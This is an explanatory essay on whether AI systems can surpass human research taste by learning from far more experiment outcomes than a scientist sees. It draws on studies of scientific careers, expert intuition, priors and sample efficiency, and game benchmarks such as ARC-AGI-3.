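# Can AI learn research taste from more outcomes than any scientist sees in a career?

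## The argument and its premises

Research taste is the skill of judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results, and of interpreting the results well afterwards. A researcher who wants a better language model might have three plausible ideas: use a different mixture of training text, change the schedule that sets how large a correction the model makes at each training step, or replace one part of the model's internal design. Testing any of them requires training a model from scratch, which takes a lot of computing time even at small sizes. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the training time for one model with 486 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) at about 45 hours on a B200, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. A researcher with 45 hours on one such chip can test only one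 of the three ideas, and has to choose it before seeing any results.

People learn to make such choices slowly, from experience. A scientist learns from perhaps a few dozen finished projects in a career, while a model could in principle train on the results of thousands or millions of experiments. Several research groups therefore expect AI systems to end up choosing better than people do. This argument combines separate claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

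### The basic terms

A *project* is a line of work on one main question, such as whether a better mixture of training text makes small models reason better, and it usually lasts months. A project contains many *runs*. A run is one execution of one experiment, which in machine learning usually means training one model once, as in the 45-hour test above.

An *outcome* is the observed result of a project or a run, as far as someone can learn from it whether the choice was good. The outcome of a run might be that the new mixture lowered the model's error by one percent, and the outcome of a project might be that nobody had found a mixture worth using after eight months. An *experiment record* is a stored description of a run together with its measured result. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each record is a triple (E, a, g). E is the environment,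 meaning the starting model, its data and settings, the computing budget and the test used to score it. The change the experimenter made is a, and the gain is g, the difference in score between the changed model and the starting one, signed so that a positive number is an improvement. For example, a record might describe a small model with a standard recipe, a change that doubled the amount of computer code in the training text, and a 0.01 reduction in error.

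A *prior* is what a learner believes or assumes before seeing the outcomes. A researcher who has read that data usually matters more than schedules has a prior in favor of the first idea. Language models also have priors, because their training data includes a great deal of writing about how people train models. *Sample efficiency* is how much a learner's judgment improves per outcome seen. If one student needs three failed runs to learn to avoid a mistake and another needs thirty, the first is ten times as sample-efficient on that lesson.

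Research taste is separate from the ability to carry out an experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models choose experiments, distinguishes implementation, which is writing, fixing and running code, from taste, which is choosing a problem, choosing experiments and interpreting their results. The test covers only part of taste, because it gives the model a fixed problem. Outcomes are much easier to collect for choices made within a problem than for the choice of the problem itself.

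### Why choosing well is worth so much

Taste matters in AI research because ideas are now plentiful and tests are expensive. Language models produce plausible ideas for almost nothing, but checking each one takes a training run. Wang and colleagues describe AI research agents (models that work through many steps on their own) as able to propose far more experiments than they can execute. Several works add that plausibility is a poor guide to which ideas will succeed. According to one of them, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), ideas from language models often look convincing to expert reviewers and then fail when someone carries them out. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) proposes narrowing the ideas to a shortlist with an outcome predictor, a model that forecasts which of two ideas will do better without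 running either.

Suppose one idea in ten works, and each test takes 45 hours of computing. A researcher who picks ideas at random will need ten runs on average to find one that works, or 450 hours. A researcher whose picks work one time in five will need five runs on average, or 225 hours. The second researcher gets twice as many successes from the same budget, without more hardware or better code. In *rTaste*, a study of the experiments that AI agents propose, Kanke (2026) points out that an agent with poor judgment wastes a limited budget even if it runs every experiment correctly.

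Jaffe and Sherburn measure research taste by comparing the computing that a human expert and a model each need to reach a given score. If the expert takes 20 hours on one chip and the model takes 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2 and, on their definition, twice the expert's taste. The multiplier applies to experiments run one after another, so doubling taste has the same effect as doubling the speed of the hardware. Doubling the number of chips instead allows more experiments at once, but adds no further rounds in which a researcher learns from one result before designing the next experiment.

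Because of that multiplier, taste is also a factor in forecasts of how fast AI will improve. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors while computing power for experiments stays limited, progress will depend heavily on how well they choose which experiments to run. As of 2026, this choice seems to be one of the parts of research that the leading companies had kept for people. Kanke cites a risk assessment by the evaluation group METR of agents inside four frontier labs, the companies that build the strongest models. METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions, although agents were already writing much of the labs' code.

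A bad choice uses up time as well as computing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, a test of how well models judge AI safety research proposals, note that some proposals are much more important or more tractable than others, and that a team can lose a great deal of time to a poor first direction.

### The four premises

With these terms, the argument that AI can overtake people at research taste runs as follows.

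1. A scientist learns taste from few outcomes.
2. Developers can give an AI system far more outcomes than that.
3. Judgment keeps improving with the number of outcomes, by enough to overcome any disadvantage in how much the system learns from each one.
4. The outcomes that developers can get in bulk teach what the important research decisions require.

Therefore AI can surpass human research taste.

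Premises 1 and 2 are about counting, and a fair comparison has to use the same unit for the scientist and the machine. The popular version of the argument compares a scientist's few dozen *projects* with a machine's millions of *runs*. But a scientist's projects also contain runs, sometimes thousands, and a log of a million runs may come from only a few hundred projects. The gap may therefore be much smaller in one unit than in the other.

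Premise 3 requires that judgment not level off too early as outcomes accumulate, and that it end up better than human judgment. Judgment could keep improving for a long time and still stay below the human level. Where luck decides part of the result, even an ideal learner will sometimes back the worse idea, however many outcomes it has seen, which limits how good judgment can get. If the best human researchers are already close to that limit, more outcomes can only close the small gap that remains. If they are far below it, a slow learner with enormous experience could pass them. Low sample efficiency is a handicap because a system that learned a hundredth as much from each outcome as a person would need a hundred times as many outcomes to match that person, even in the simplest case, where each outcome adds as much as the last.

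Premise 4 is about relevance. The outcomes available in bulk come mostly from small, cheap runs that produce a numerical result. The most important decisions are different, such as which problem a group should spend a year on, or whether to put a new method into a training run that costs many millions of dollars. Some of these decisions may have no outcome to record. Baig and colleagues give examples from AI safety, where much research involves forecasting the risks of systems that do not exist yet, or deciding whether a model is being deceptive, which means working out what the model believes and intends. No measurement settles such questions, so Baig and colleagues scored models by their agreement with experienced researchers. Training on that kind of score teaches a system to match human judgment, so it is poorly suited to producing a system that surpasses it.

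The conclusion is only that AI can learn research taste, so the argument needs no premise about when it will, or about whether anyone will pay for the training data. The conclusion may also hold for some parts of taste and not others. For example, the four premises might be true of choosing the next run within a fixed problem but not of choosing the problem.

If a premise is false, the argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true. Learning from more outcomes is only one of several ways to improve judgment. A system could also start from a better prior, learn more from each outcome than people do, or reason about each proposed experiment for far longer than a person would have the patience to. Evidence that a model chooses well is therefore not yet evidence that it learned to do so from many outcomes.

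### Who has made the argument

Wen, Si and colleagues state the argument most clearly in the introduction to *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (June 2025). They note that many promising ideas turn out not to work, and that because the only way to find out is to build them, the failures use up a lot of labor and computing. Predicting the results beforehand would help, though they acknowledge that this is "a seemingly impossible task". They hypothesize that language models can do it better than human experts. People build up research intuition through experience, they write, while language models can acquire it more efficiently by reading countless papers and analyzing their results, and might find patterns too subtle for people to notice.

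Three of the four premises are easy to find in that passage: human intuition comes from limited experience, a model can take in vastly more, and the larger intake leads to better judgment. The word "efficiently" could mislead, because Wen and colleagues attribute the model's advantage to the number of results it can read. Sample efficiency, in the sense used here, would mean learning more than a person does from each result. Premise 4 is an unstated assumption that comparisons in published papers teach what a researcher needs to know about a new idea. Wen and colleagues then tested the hypothesis by training a model on thousands of pairs of published ideas and comparing it with human experts.

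Other groups hold versions of the same view and differ mainly in what they count as an outcome. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations, and defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. It trains a judging model on citations and reports that the model's judgment improves with more data and larger models, which is a direct claim about premise 3. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* proposes AI researchers that come up with ideas, run the experiments and keep learning from the results, so that computing power can be turned into discoveries at scale. Lin and colleagues argue that deciding what to try is the remaining bottleneck for research agents, and that learning from past experiments is the natural way to improve it.

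Wang and colleagues have the plan closest to the pure form of the argument. They gathered 2,653 experiment records, which took 171,862 hours on H100 chips to produce, or about 65 hours per record. So far they have only given records to existing models to read. Their long-term aim is to train dedicated models on large and varied collections of records, so that knowledge from each experiment carries over to the next. Producing far more outcomes just for training would take a lot of computing time. Developers would need much less extra computing if they used outcomes from research they were going to do anyway.

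These differences matter for premise 4. A citation count reflects what other scientists found useful or fashionable years later. A results table in a paper shows which method won, usually in a comparison designed by the inventors of one of the methods. A record of a run gives a measured effect under known conditions but doesn't show whether the effect was worth looking for. A model could become an excellent judge of any one of these and stay mediocre at the others.

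### Where the objections fall

The objection that small runs differ from large ones challenges premise 4. Some methods help only small models or only large ones, and most of the runs in any log are small. Results can also fail to carry over between training setups for models of the same size. Nanochat, one of the small setups that Wang and colleagues studied, already used a procedure called Muon to calculate the corrections made to the model during training. They used a simple statistical method to predict the effect of a variant of Muon there from the most similar changes in the records of other setups. Most of those changes had helped, so the method predicted that the model's error score would improve by 0.018. Instead, it worsened by 0.036. The records were accurate, but they showed the effect of such changes on models that did not already use Muon.

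Outcomes can also become irrelevant as they age. *Research is exploration*, an online post, treats taste as a stock that builds up through observing experiments and loses value as the frontier of research moves on. The post leaves open how fast taste loses value and how well it carries over from one part of a field to another. If it loses value quickly, a huge archive of old experiments gives a model a one-time boost of uncertain size.

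One objection to premise 3 is that people learn a great deal from each outcome. A person who watches a run fail can ask why it failed, check the explanation and apply the lesson to cases that look nothing like the first. The more people learn this way, the more outcomes a less efficient learner needs to catch up, and the more it matters whether its learning curve flattens before then.

One objection to premise 2 is that logs are repetitive. A thousand runs that differ only in one setting may carry no more information than a handful of unrelated experiments, so the number of entries in a log can greatly overstate how much there is to learn from it. Premise 1 has the opposite problem, because counting only finished projects understates the experience scientists learn from. They also see their own runs, read papers, hear about their colleagues' failures and have supervisors who correct their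 plans.

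## How many research outcomes a scientist learns from

Premise 1 is that a scientist learns taste from few outcomes. Someone who leads two projects a year for 30 years will have led only 60. The total is higher if it includes runs, papers and other people's projects, and data on how much scientists publish and read give a rough idea of how much higher.

### Four counts for a 30-year career

The most useful figures on publication rates come from *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014), which used Scopus, a large database of scientific publications. About 15 million authors published between 1996 and 2011. Roughly 1% of them published every year, with a median of 94 publications over the 16 years. Authors who missed only one year had a median of 53. The median for all authors outside the 1% was one.

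The persistent authors are the better comparison, because the argument is about surpassing good researchers. A scientist who published at their pace, or at the pace of authors who missed one year, would produce between 99 and 176 papers in a 30-year career. Other people led many of those papers, but the data don't show how many, so any split is an assumption. Suppose the scientist led a third of the papers, each paper came from one project, and one project produced nothing for every two that produced a paper. The scientist would then have led about 50 to 90 projects and supervised, or watched closely as a collaborator, another 100 to 180.

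Students account for part of the second figure. Richard Larson of MIT and colleagues estimated that a professor trains 6.3 PhD students in a career in the biological and medical sciences and 19.0 in environmental engineering, the highest number they found (*US PhD production is flooding the market for professorships*, Physics Today). At three projects per student, that would be roughly 20 to 60 student projects.

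The number of single experiments a scientist runs is a guess. A scientist who runs two a week, 45 weeks a year, and stops after ten years to supervise others completes 900. One who runs twenty a week for all 30 years completes 27,000. In machine learning, computing power limits the number. At 65 hours per run, the average in the records that Wang and colleagues gathered, one chip running continuously for 30 years would finish about 4,000 runs.

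Reading is better documented. Tenopir, King and colleagues (2015), in *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use*, surveyed faculty at five American universities in 2012 and counted an article as read only if the reader had gone past the abstract into the body. Science and social science faculty reported reading about 264 articles a year on average. Tenopir, Christian and Kaufman (2019), in *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles*, repeated the survey internationally in 2018 and got an average of 239 a year. The median was only ten a month, or 120 a year, because a few heavy readers raised the average. About a third of the readings were of articles the person had already read. Both surveys relied on memory and had low response rates, so the figures are rough. Excluding repeats, a scientist would read about 2,400 different articles over a career at the 2018 median, or 5,300 at the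 2012 average. One talk or group meeting a week would add about 1,350 results.

| What counts as one outcome | Assumed rate | Total over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| A project led | 1.7 to 3 a year | 50 to 90 |
| A project supervised or watched closely | 3.3 to 6 a year | 100 to 180 |
| A run or bench experiment | 2 a week for 10 years, up to 20 a week for 30 years | 900 to 27,000 |
| A result read or heard about | 80 to 176 new articles a year, plus 45 talks or meetings | 3,800 to 6,600 |

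The rows can't be added up, because the runs are parts of the projects. The comparison with a machine depends heavily on which unit is used. A log of a million runs contains over 10,000 times as many outcomes as a scientist's 50 to 90 projects, but only about 40 to 1,100 times as many as the scientist's own runs. One busy researcher might produce as many records in a few years as the 2,653 of Wang and colleagues.

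The gap in reading is larger than the gap in runs. Scopus added 25.8 million items in the 16 years that Ioannidis and colleagues studied, and a scientist who reads 5,300 articles in a lifetime has read about one in 5,000 of them. Most of the rest belong to other fields and would teach the scientist little about their own. Still, the hypothesis of Wen and colleagues is about reading papers, so this is the relevant comparison for it.

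### What second-hand outcomes are worth

Scientists usually learn less from an outcome they read about than from one they waited for. A reader didn't have to choose what to try, so they made no prediction that the result could contradict. Papers also leave out most of what went wrong, so a scientist who learned only from journals would see many methods that beat their rivals and hardly any of the ideas that people dropped after three weeks. Some reading is also redundant. When Tenopir and colleagues asked faculty about the last article they had read, three-quarters said they had already known the information in it.

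Supervisors and colleagues fill part of this gap because they know about the failures. A supervisor might tell a student that the group tried the same idea four years ago and that it failed because the data were too noisy. The student then learns in a minute both the result and its cause, which took someone else a year to find out. Watching a project from close by is also valuable, because the observer hears the plan before the result is in and can privately predict the outcome. Readers can do something similar by guessing what a paper found before they look at its results.

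Premise 1 is therefore true if we count only the projects a scientist leads, but doubtful if we count everything they run, watch or read about. Whether the larger count matters depends on how many of those outcomes can improve anyone's judgment.

### When experience produces good intuition

Delay is one of several things that can keep a scientist from learning from an outcome. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, an online essay, points out that finding out which ideas are good requires sparse results that arrive long after the idea. A scientist who starts three projects a year and needs four years to see whether one of them mattered will have started twelve more before learning the answer.

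Chance also limits what a scientist can learn from outcomes. Suppose bold projects succeed 30% of the time and safe ones 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a scientist would need to see about 290 projects of each kind, which is several careers' worth. If the rates were 50% and 10%, about 20 of each would be enough. A scientist who sees dozens of projects can therefore detect large differences in success rates, but not small ones.

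A scientist may also not know why an experiment succeeded or failed. When a run fails, the idea may be wrong, the code may contain a bug, or the settings that suited the old method may not suit the new one. In *Zen and the Art of AI Research* (2026), an essay of advice to beginners, the AI researcher Jack Morris warns that most good results come from a bug, where the experimenter measured the wrong thing and believed the result. Someone who takes such a result at face value learns a false lesson.

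*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) is the best-known psychological account of which kinds of experience lead to reliable intuition. The two had spent their careers on opposite sides of the question. Daniel Kahneman had documented the errors of confident professionals, and Gary Klein had studied experts whose snap judgments were very good, such as commanders of firefighting crews. They agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. First, the environment must be regular, with stable relationships between the cues a person can notice and what happens next. Second, the person must have a chance to learn those relationships, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

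Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well, since a building usually gives signs before it collapses and the commander soon learns whether it did. Picking individual stocks doesn't meet the first, because the price already reflects any public sign that a stock will rise. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. In poker, the better bet often loses, but over many hands it wins reliably enough for players to learn which bets are better.

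Kahneman and Klein also discuss what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called wicked environments, where feedback misleads. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands, and his predictions were usually right because he infected the patients he had picked out.

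Kahneman and Klein think people usually have real expertise in some parts of their job and none in others. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. People can't tell which judgments to trust by how confident they feel, since a baseless hunch can feel as certain as a sound one. So it makes sense to assess each part of research taste separately. The eight AI researchers and engineers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* made one such division, between planning a research direction and planning the experiments within it.

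Choosing the next run meets the conditions fairly well. The result is a number that arrives within hours or days, and the setup stays mostly the same between runs, so a pattern noticed one day is likely to hold a few days later. Bugs and chance make the feedback somewhat ambiguous, but the researcher can often repeat a suspicious run or change one thing and try again. Over a few years, a researcher makes hundreds or thousands of these decisions and sees the result of each one promptly, which is close to the kind of practice that produces skilled nurses and chess players.

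Choosing projects is a poor setting for learning from experience. Feedback takes months or years, and the field has usually moved on by then. A scientist sees only dozens of cases, each with a different topic, team and tools. They also never see how the projects they turned down would have gone, so they can't learn which ones they were wrong to reject. Their judgment can also affect the outcome. A senior scientist who believes in a project gives it the best student and the most computing time, and the project then does well partly for that reason. Scientists also get little practice at choosing projects. According to Owen's overview of the interviews, high-level planning takes up relatively little dedicated time, although it is crucial to how productive a project is.

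Machines might still choose projects well even if scientists don't. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies comparing the judgments of professionals, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. The usual reason is that people struggle to detect weak cues and apply them consistently, while a formula can do both. If project choice offers only weak cues, a system trained on a great many projects might find some that no scientist could learn from a single career.

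But the same article lists what a formula needs: confidence that it uses the right variables, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, and conditions unlikely to change and make it obsolete. Choosing runs within a fixed setup can meet these requirements. For choosing projects, the measure of success is disputed, the cases are dissimilar, and the conditions change constantly. Good training data are hardest to get for choosing projects, which is also where scientists have the fewest outcomes to learn from.

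### Do scientists get better at picking winners?

If outcomes taught scientists to choose better projects, their later work should be more successful than their earlier work. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tested a similar prediction in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the Physical Review journals for at least 20 years, had at least ten papers in total, and had never gone more than about five years without publishing. They measured each paper's impact by the citations it received in its first ten years.

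For every physicist, they then found the most cited paper and noted its place in the sequence. If someone's most cited paper was the 17th of 48, its relative position was 17/48, or about 0.35. Across all the careers, the distribution of these positions was flat, so the most cited paper was as likely to be the first as the last or any one in between.

By calendar time, however, most physicists published their top paper in the first 20 years. Sinatra and colleagues kept each physicist's publication dates fixed and randomly shuffled the citation counts among that physicist's papers. The shuffled careers had an early peak statistically indistinguishable from the real one. The peak came from how many papers physicists wrote at each stage, with no sign that the papers got better or worse. The flat distribution also appeared in data from six other fields, including biology, chemistry and economics.

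They went on to fit a simple model in which the citations to a paper are

c = Q × p,

where Q is a number belonging to the scientist and p is a number belonging to the paper, drawn at random from the same distribution for everyone. A scientist with a Q of 4 gets, on average, twice the citations of one with a Q of 2. Q hardly changed over a career. Among 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Sinatra and colleagues compared the value from the first half of each person's papers with the value from the second half, and for 95% of them the difference was no bigger than chance would produce.

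The fitted model also shows how noisy citations are as a signal. On a logarithmic scale, the variance was 0.21 for Q and 0.93 for p, and the two were uncorrelated. Differences between scientists therefore account for 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93), or about 18%, of the variation, and differences among papers by the same scientist account for the other 82%. A physicist trying to learn from citations which of their own choices were good would be looking for a pattern in that 82%, which is all luck in the model.

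Taken at face value, this is evidence against the idea that people learn taste from outcomes. Decades of publishing, reading and mentoring didn't make the average physicist any better at producing a highly cited paper. If people learn almost nothing about picking winners from outcomes, a career may contain too few of them, which would favor an AI trained on millions. It's also possible that there is little to learn, in which case the AI would do hardly any better. The career data don't show which explanation is right.

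However, the finding shouldn't be taken at face value, because citations are a poor measure of taste. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) describes studies that traced misprints as they spread between reference lists and concluded that authors copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. A paper can therefore gain citations partly because it already has many. Citations do carry some information, since purely random citing would not produce the stable differences between scientists that Sinatra and colleagues found, but they could easily be noisy enough to hide a modest improvement in judgment.

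Scientists' ambitions also change over their careers. A young physicist needs papers that other people will notice soon, while a tenured one can spend five years on an unfashionable question or take a minor part in students' projects to help them get started. If judgment improves while the problems get harder, citations per paper could stay flat.

The data also include only published papers. Much of good taste is dropping a bad idea after two weeks instead of two years, and an abandoned project has no citation count. Scientists who got better at this would write more papers, but their average paper might be no better. Productivity did grow over careers, almost threefold for the physicists with the most cited top papers. Some of that growth is surely due to funding and students, so it doesn't prove that judgment improved, but scientists could have learned a lot that would not show up in the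 flat distribution.

The sample also excludes people who left science early. Those who stayed may have learned most of their taste as students, before the data could show any improvement, which would fit with a Q that is stable from the first papers onward. Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know where Q comes from, and that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected something other than ability. In the model, scientists pick projects at random and differ only in what they make of them, but a physicist who always picked better projects than their colleagues would also get a higher Q. The result is therefore compatible with large and lasting differences in taste. It counts against the narrower claim that experience after the first few papers makes people much better at choosing projects that others will cite.

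The citation record doesn't show how well scientists choose which experiments to run, so this evidence doesn't apply to that skill. A physicist could become far better at designing the next experiment over 20 years and still have the same chance of writing a famous paper.

### What researchers say about learning taste

Researchers who write about taste tend to describe it as slow to learn and hard to teach. Morris says that nobody teaches people directly how to do AI research, and that they have to learn it by both reading and building things. He expects most great researchers to have worked in obscurity for a long time before they succeeded. He also thinks people can read too many papers, and advises them to try a problem themselves and read the literature only when they run out of ideas. If he is right, reading the thousands of articles in the fourth row of the table is a poor substitute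 for trying a smaller number of things.

But Morris doubts that more experience always helps. He has seen researchers who trained before very large models existed continue to design methods that work at a small scale but will obviously fail at a larger one. What they learned from their early outcomes was true at the time but no longer is. He notes that most of the people running the technical side of OpenAI are under 35, and that many important decision-makers behind ChatGPT are under 30. He concludes that nobody has a huge advantage from experience in such a young field.

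An AI researcher who starts at 22 and is making important decisions at 30 has had eight years of experience, so a 30-year career is too long a period to use here. At the rates in the table, they would have led 13 to 24 projects and closely watched another 27 to 48, some of them too recent for anyone to know how they turned out.

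## Why people can learn judgment from few outcomes

Twenty projects may be enough if a researcher learns a lot from each one. A student who loses a month because test questions leaked into the training data will check for leaks for the rest of their career. One outcome is enough because the student already knew what a test is for (a good prior) and found out exactly what went wrong, not just that the project failed (rich feedback). If people usually have both, an AI's advantage from seeing more outcomes may be small.

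### What a prior is worth

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a certain kind of idea works, such as filtering the training text more strictly, and the true rate is 20%. Statisticians often describe a belief about such a rate with a Beta distribution, which has two numbers, a and b. They work like a tally of past cases, with a successes and b failures, so the best estimate is a / (a + b). After n new cases with k successes, the estimate becomes

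(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The researcher starts with a = 10 and b = 40, a prior equivalent to 50 past cases with 10 successes. After five new cases with two successes, the researcher's estimate moves from 20% to 12/55, or 22%. A learner with no prior experience starts with a = 1 and b = 1, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After the same five cases, this learner estimates 3/7, or 43%. If a rival kind of idea works 30% of the time, the researcher correctly prefers the rival, while the second learner wrongly prefers the original kind. After 500 cases with 100 successes, the second learner estimates 101/502, or 20%, and makes the same choice the researcher made after five.

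The learner would not have needed all 500 cases. The last column of the table shows how many cases a learner needs before its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls to 5 percentage points. The table also includes two researchers who are wrong but just as confident as the first.

| Starting belief | Estimate after 5 cases, 2 successes | Estimate after 500 cases, 100 successes | Cases needed |
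|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, worth 50 cases | 22% | 20% | 0 |
| No prior | 43% | 20% | about 60 |
| 35%, worth 50 cases | 35% | 21% | about 125 |
| 60%, worth 50 cases | 58% | 24% | about 380 |

A researcher with the right prior needs about 60 fewer cases than one with no prior. A prior centered on 35% adds about 60 cases, and the researcher who starts at 60% needs over 300 extra cases to correct the mistake. A strong prior therefore speeds up learning only in fields where it is roughly true.

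If the researcher personally ran all 50 cases behind their prior, they have seen 55 outcomes rather than five, and they are less efficient than they appear. A prior makes people efficient only if they got it without running so many cases themselves, from evolution, childhood, school or other people's work.

### Games without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on prior knowledge. They built a browser game in which a figure climbs ladders, collects a key and opens a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then made several versions with different pictures but the same rules and layout. For each version, they recruited a separate group of 120 people online and asked them to finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys, without telling them the goal.

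People finished the original game in 1.8 minutes on average. When plain colored blocks replaced the objects, they took 4.3 minutes. With misleading pictures, such as ice cream where the spikes had been, they took 6.1 minutes, so a wrong prior was worse than none. Covering the platforms with decoy blocks, so that the real objects no longer stood out, raised the time to 7.7 minutes. When Dubey and colleagues hid all these visual cues at once, people took 20 minutes and died 40 times, compared with 3.3 times in the original. So many gave up that the experimenters had to raise the pay, which suggests that even 20 minutes understates the difficulty.

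For comparison, they ran a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards and starts with no information about keys or ladders. It succeeded only on a smaller game, where it needed about 4 million actions, compared with about 3,000 for people. Changing the pictures to give fewer familiar cues raised the number of actions people needed to 6,500 but made little difference to the program's.

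Visual cues are probably only part of the human advantage. Hiding them made people about 11 times slower, while the gap between people and the program was more than 1,300-fold. The two figures come from different games, so the comparison is rough. The rest of the gap could come from knowledge that people could still use with the redrawn pictures, such as that things fall and that games have goals, or from a better way of learning.

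Another of their games shows that a wrong prior can hurt performance. It contained a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### What a failed run can teach

Learning only whether an idea succeeded or failed provides at most one bit of information, enough to decide between two equally likely explanations. If only one idea in five works, each result provides about 0.72 bits on average, because failure is expected. Picking out one explanation from 1,000 equally likely ones takes about ten bits, or at least 14 such results, even if chance plays no part.

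Researchers usually see far more than an experiment's final score. Suppose a training run with a stricter text filter ends with an error 0.01 higher than before. Someone who sees only this number will conclude that the filter was a bad idea. The researcher also looks at the loss curve, which tracks the model's error throughout training. It is smooth, so the training didn't break down. The error is lower on ordinary prose but much higher on computer code. The researcher then reads the deleted text and finds that the filter threw away most of the code because it treated curly brackets as garbage. From one failed run, they have learned that the filter helps with prose, why it hurt with code, and what to check in every future filter.

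A record like those of Wang and colleagues contains a single gain, so it would show a model only that the filter made the result 0.01 worse. The model might wrongly learn to avoid filters.

Explanations can be wrong too. The curly-bracket explanation is a guess until someone reruns the experiment with code exempted from the filter.

Experiments provide good evidence that knowing how a result came about makes learning faster. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, used a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. They showed 40 people one image of an unfamiliar character and asked them to find another example of it among 20 characters. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. The participants were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% for a standard image-recognition network and 8.0%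 for a network designed for this kind of task.

Lake and colleagues also wrote a program that treats each character as a series of pen strokes and works out which strokes could have produced the image. Its error rate was 3.3%, slightly lower than people's. The program and the networks were trained on images from the same 30 alphabets, but only the program also received recordings of the pen strokes. When Lake and colleagues cut the training to five alphabets, in two different selections, the program's error rate rose only to 4.3% and 4.0%, while the standard network's rose to 24.0% and 22.3%.

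The pen strokes were rich feedback, and the finished images were more like a log of final scores. But the program also had a strong prior, since its designers had built in the idea that characters consist of strokes joined in certain ways. When they allowed only one stroke per character, errors rose to 14.0%. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of rich feedback from that of a strong prior. In practice the two probably depend on each other, since a researcher who knew nothing about text filters would learn little from a list of deleted documents.

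Besides recognizing a character from one example, people could, for instance, draw new versions of it or invent others in the same style. The program did well at these tasks too, but in *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) noted that no new algorithm had yet attempted all five of their tasks together.

### How quickly current models learn unfamiliar games

Both experiments compared people with machines that are now old, but people still had a clear lead at the start of 2026. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 popular games from the Apple App Store and Steam and gave 106 people two minutes at each game they played. Seven leading models played the same games, which paused after each second of play while the model decided what to do. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score. The models did worst in games that require memory,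 planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in simpler games. It compared 32 people with eight language models that reason before they answer, using twelve grid games whose rules the players had to discover. The models saw the grid as text and were given some general hints about games of this kind. The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while older reinforcement learning programs needed orders of magnitude more.

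However, people solved 75% of the levels and the models between 11% and 65%. The comparison of speed only counts levels that a model won at least once, so it probably makes the weaker models look faster than they are. People also learned more from winning. After their first win, they needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models needed 45 to 88. Some models repeated the exact route of their first win, even when they had described a shorter one in their reasoning. Botos and colleagues saw less of this repetition in larger models.

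Then the strongest models caught up on a test built to measure this ability. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without hurting its score. The test therefore measures how much experience a learner uses, regardless of computing. This is sensible for research, since a 45-hour training run usually costs more than thinking about it.

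At launch, the best model scored 0.51%. The score squares the ratio of human actions to the player's, as *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) explains, so a model that completes a level with ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets only 1% for it. This makes the gap between models and people look larger than it was. By July the best verified score was 7.78%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

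The human baseline is fair. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's account of the human tests, describes 458 members of the public who each got one attempt at a game and the same information as the models. Its table for the 25 public games lists 342 attempts, of which 145 succeeded, so many people never finished. The baseline for a level is the median among players who completed it, which means Astra beat the typical successful player.

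How fast a model learns also depends heavily on what it does with its observations. Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) took an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33% on the public games. They had it write down each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything it had seen, and plan its moves inside the program. Its score rose to 95.35%, with a small part of the gain coming from a second attempt at the hardest games. The model was the same and each move gave it no extra information, but it learned more from each one because it built and tested an explanation, much like the researcher with the text filter.

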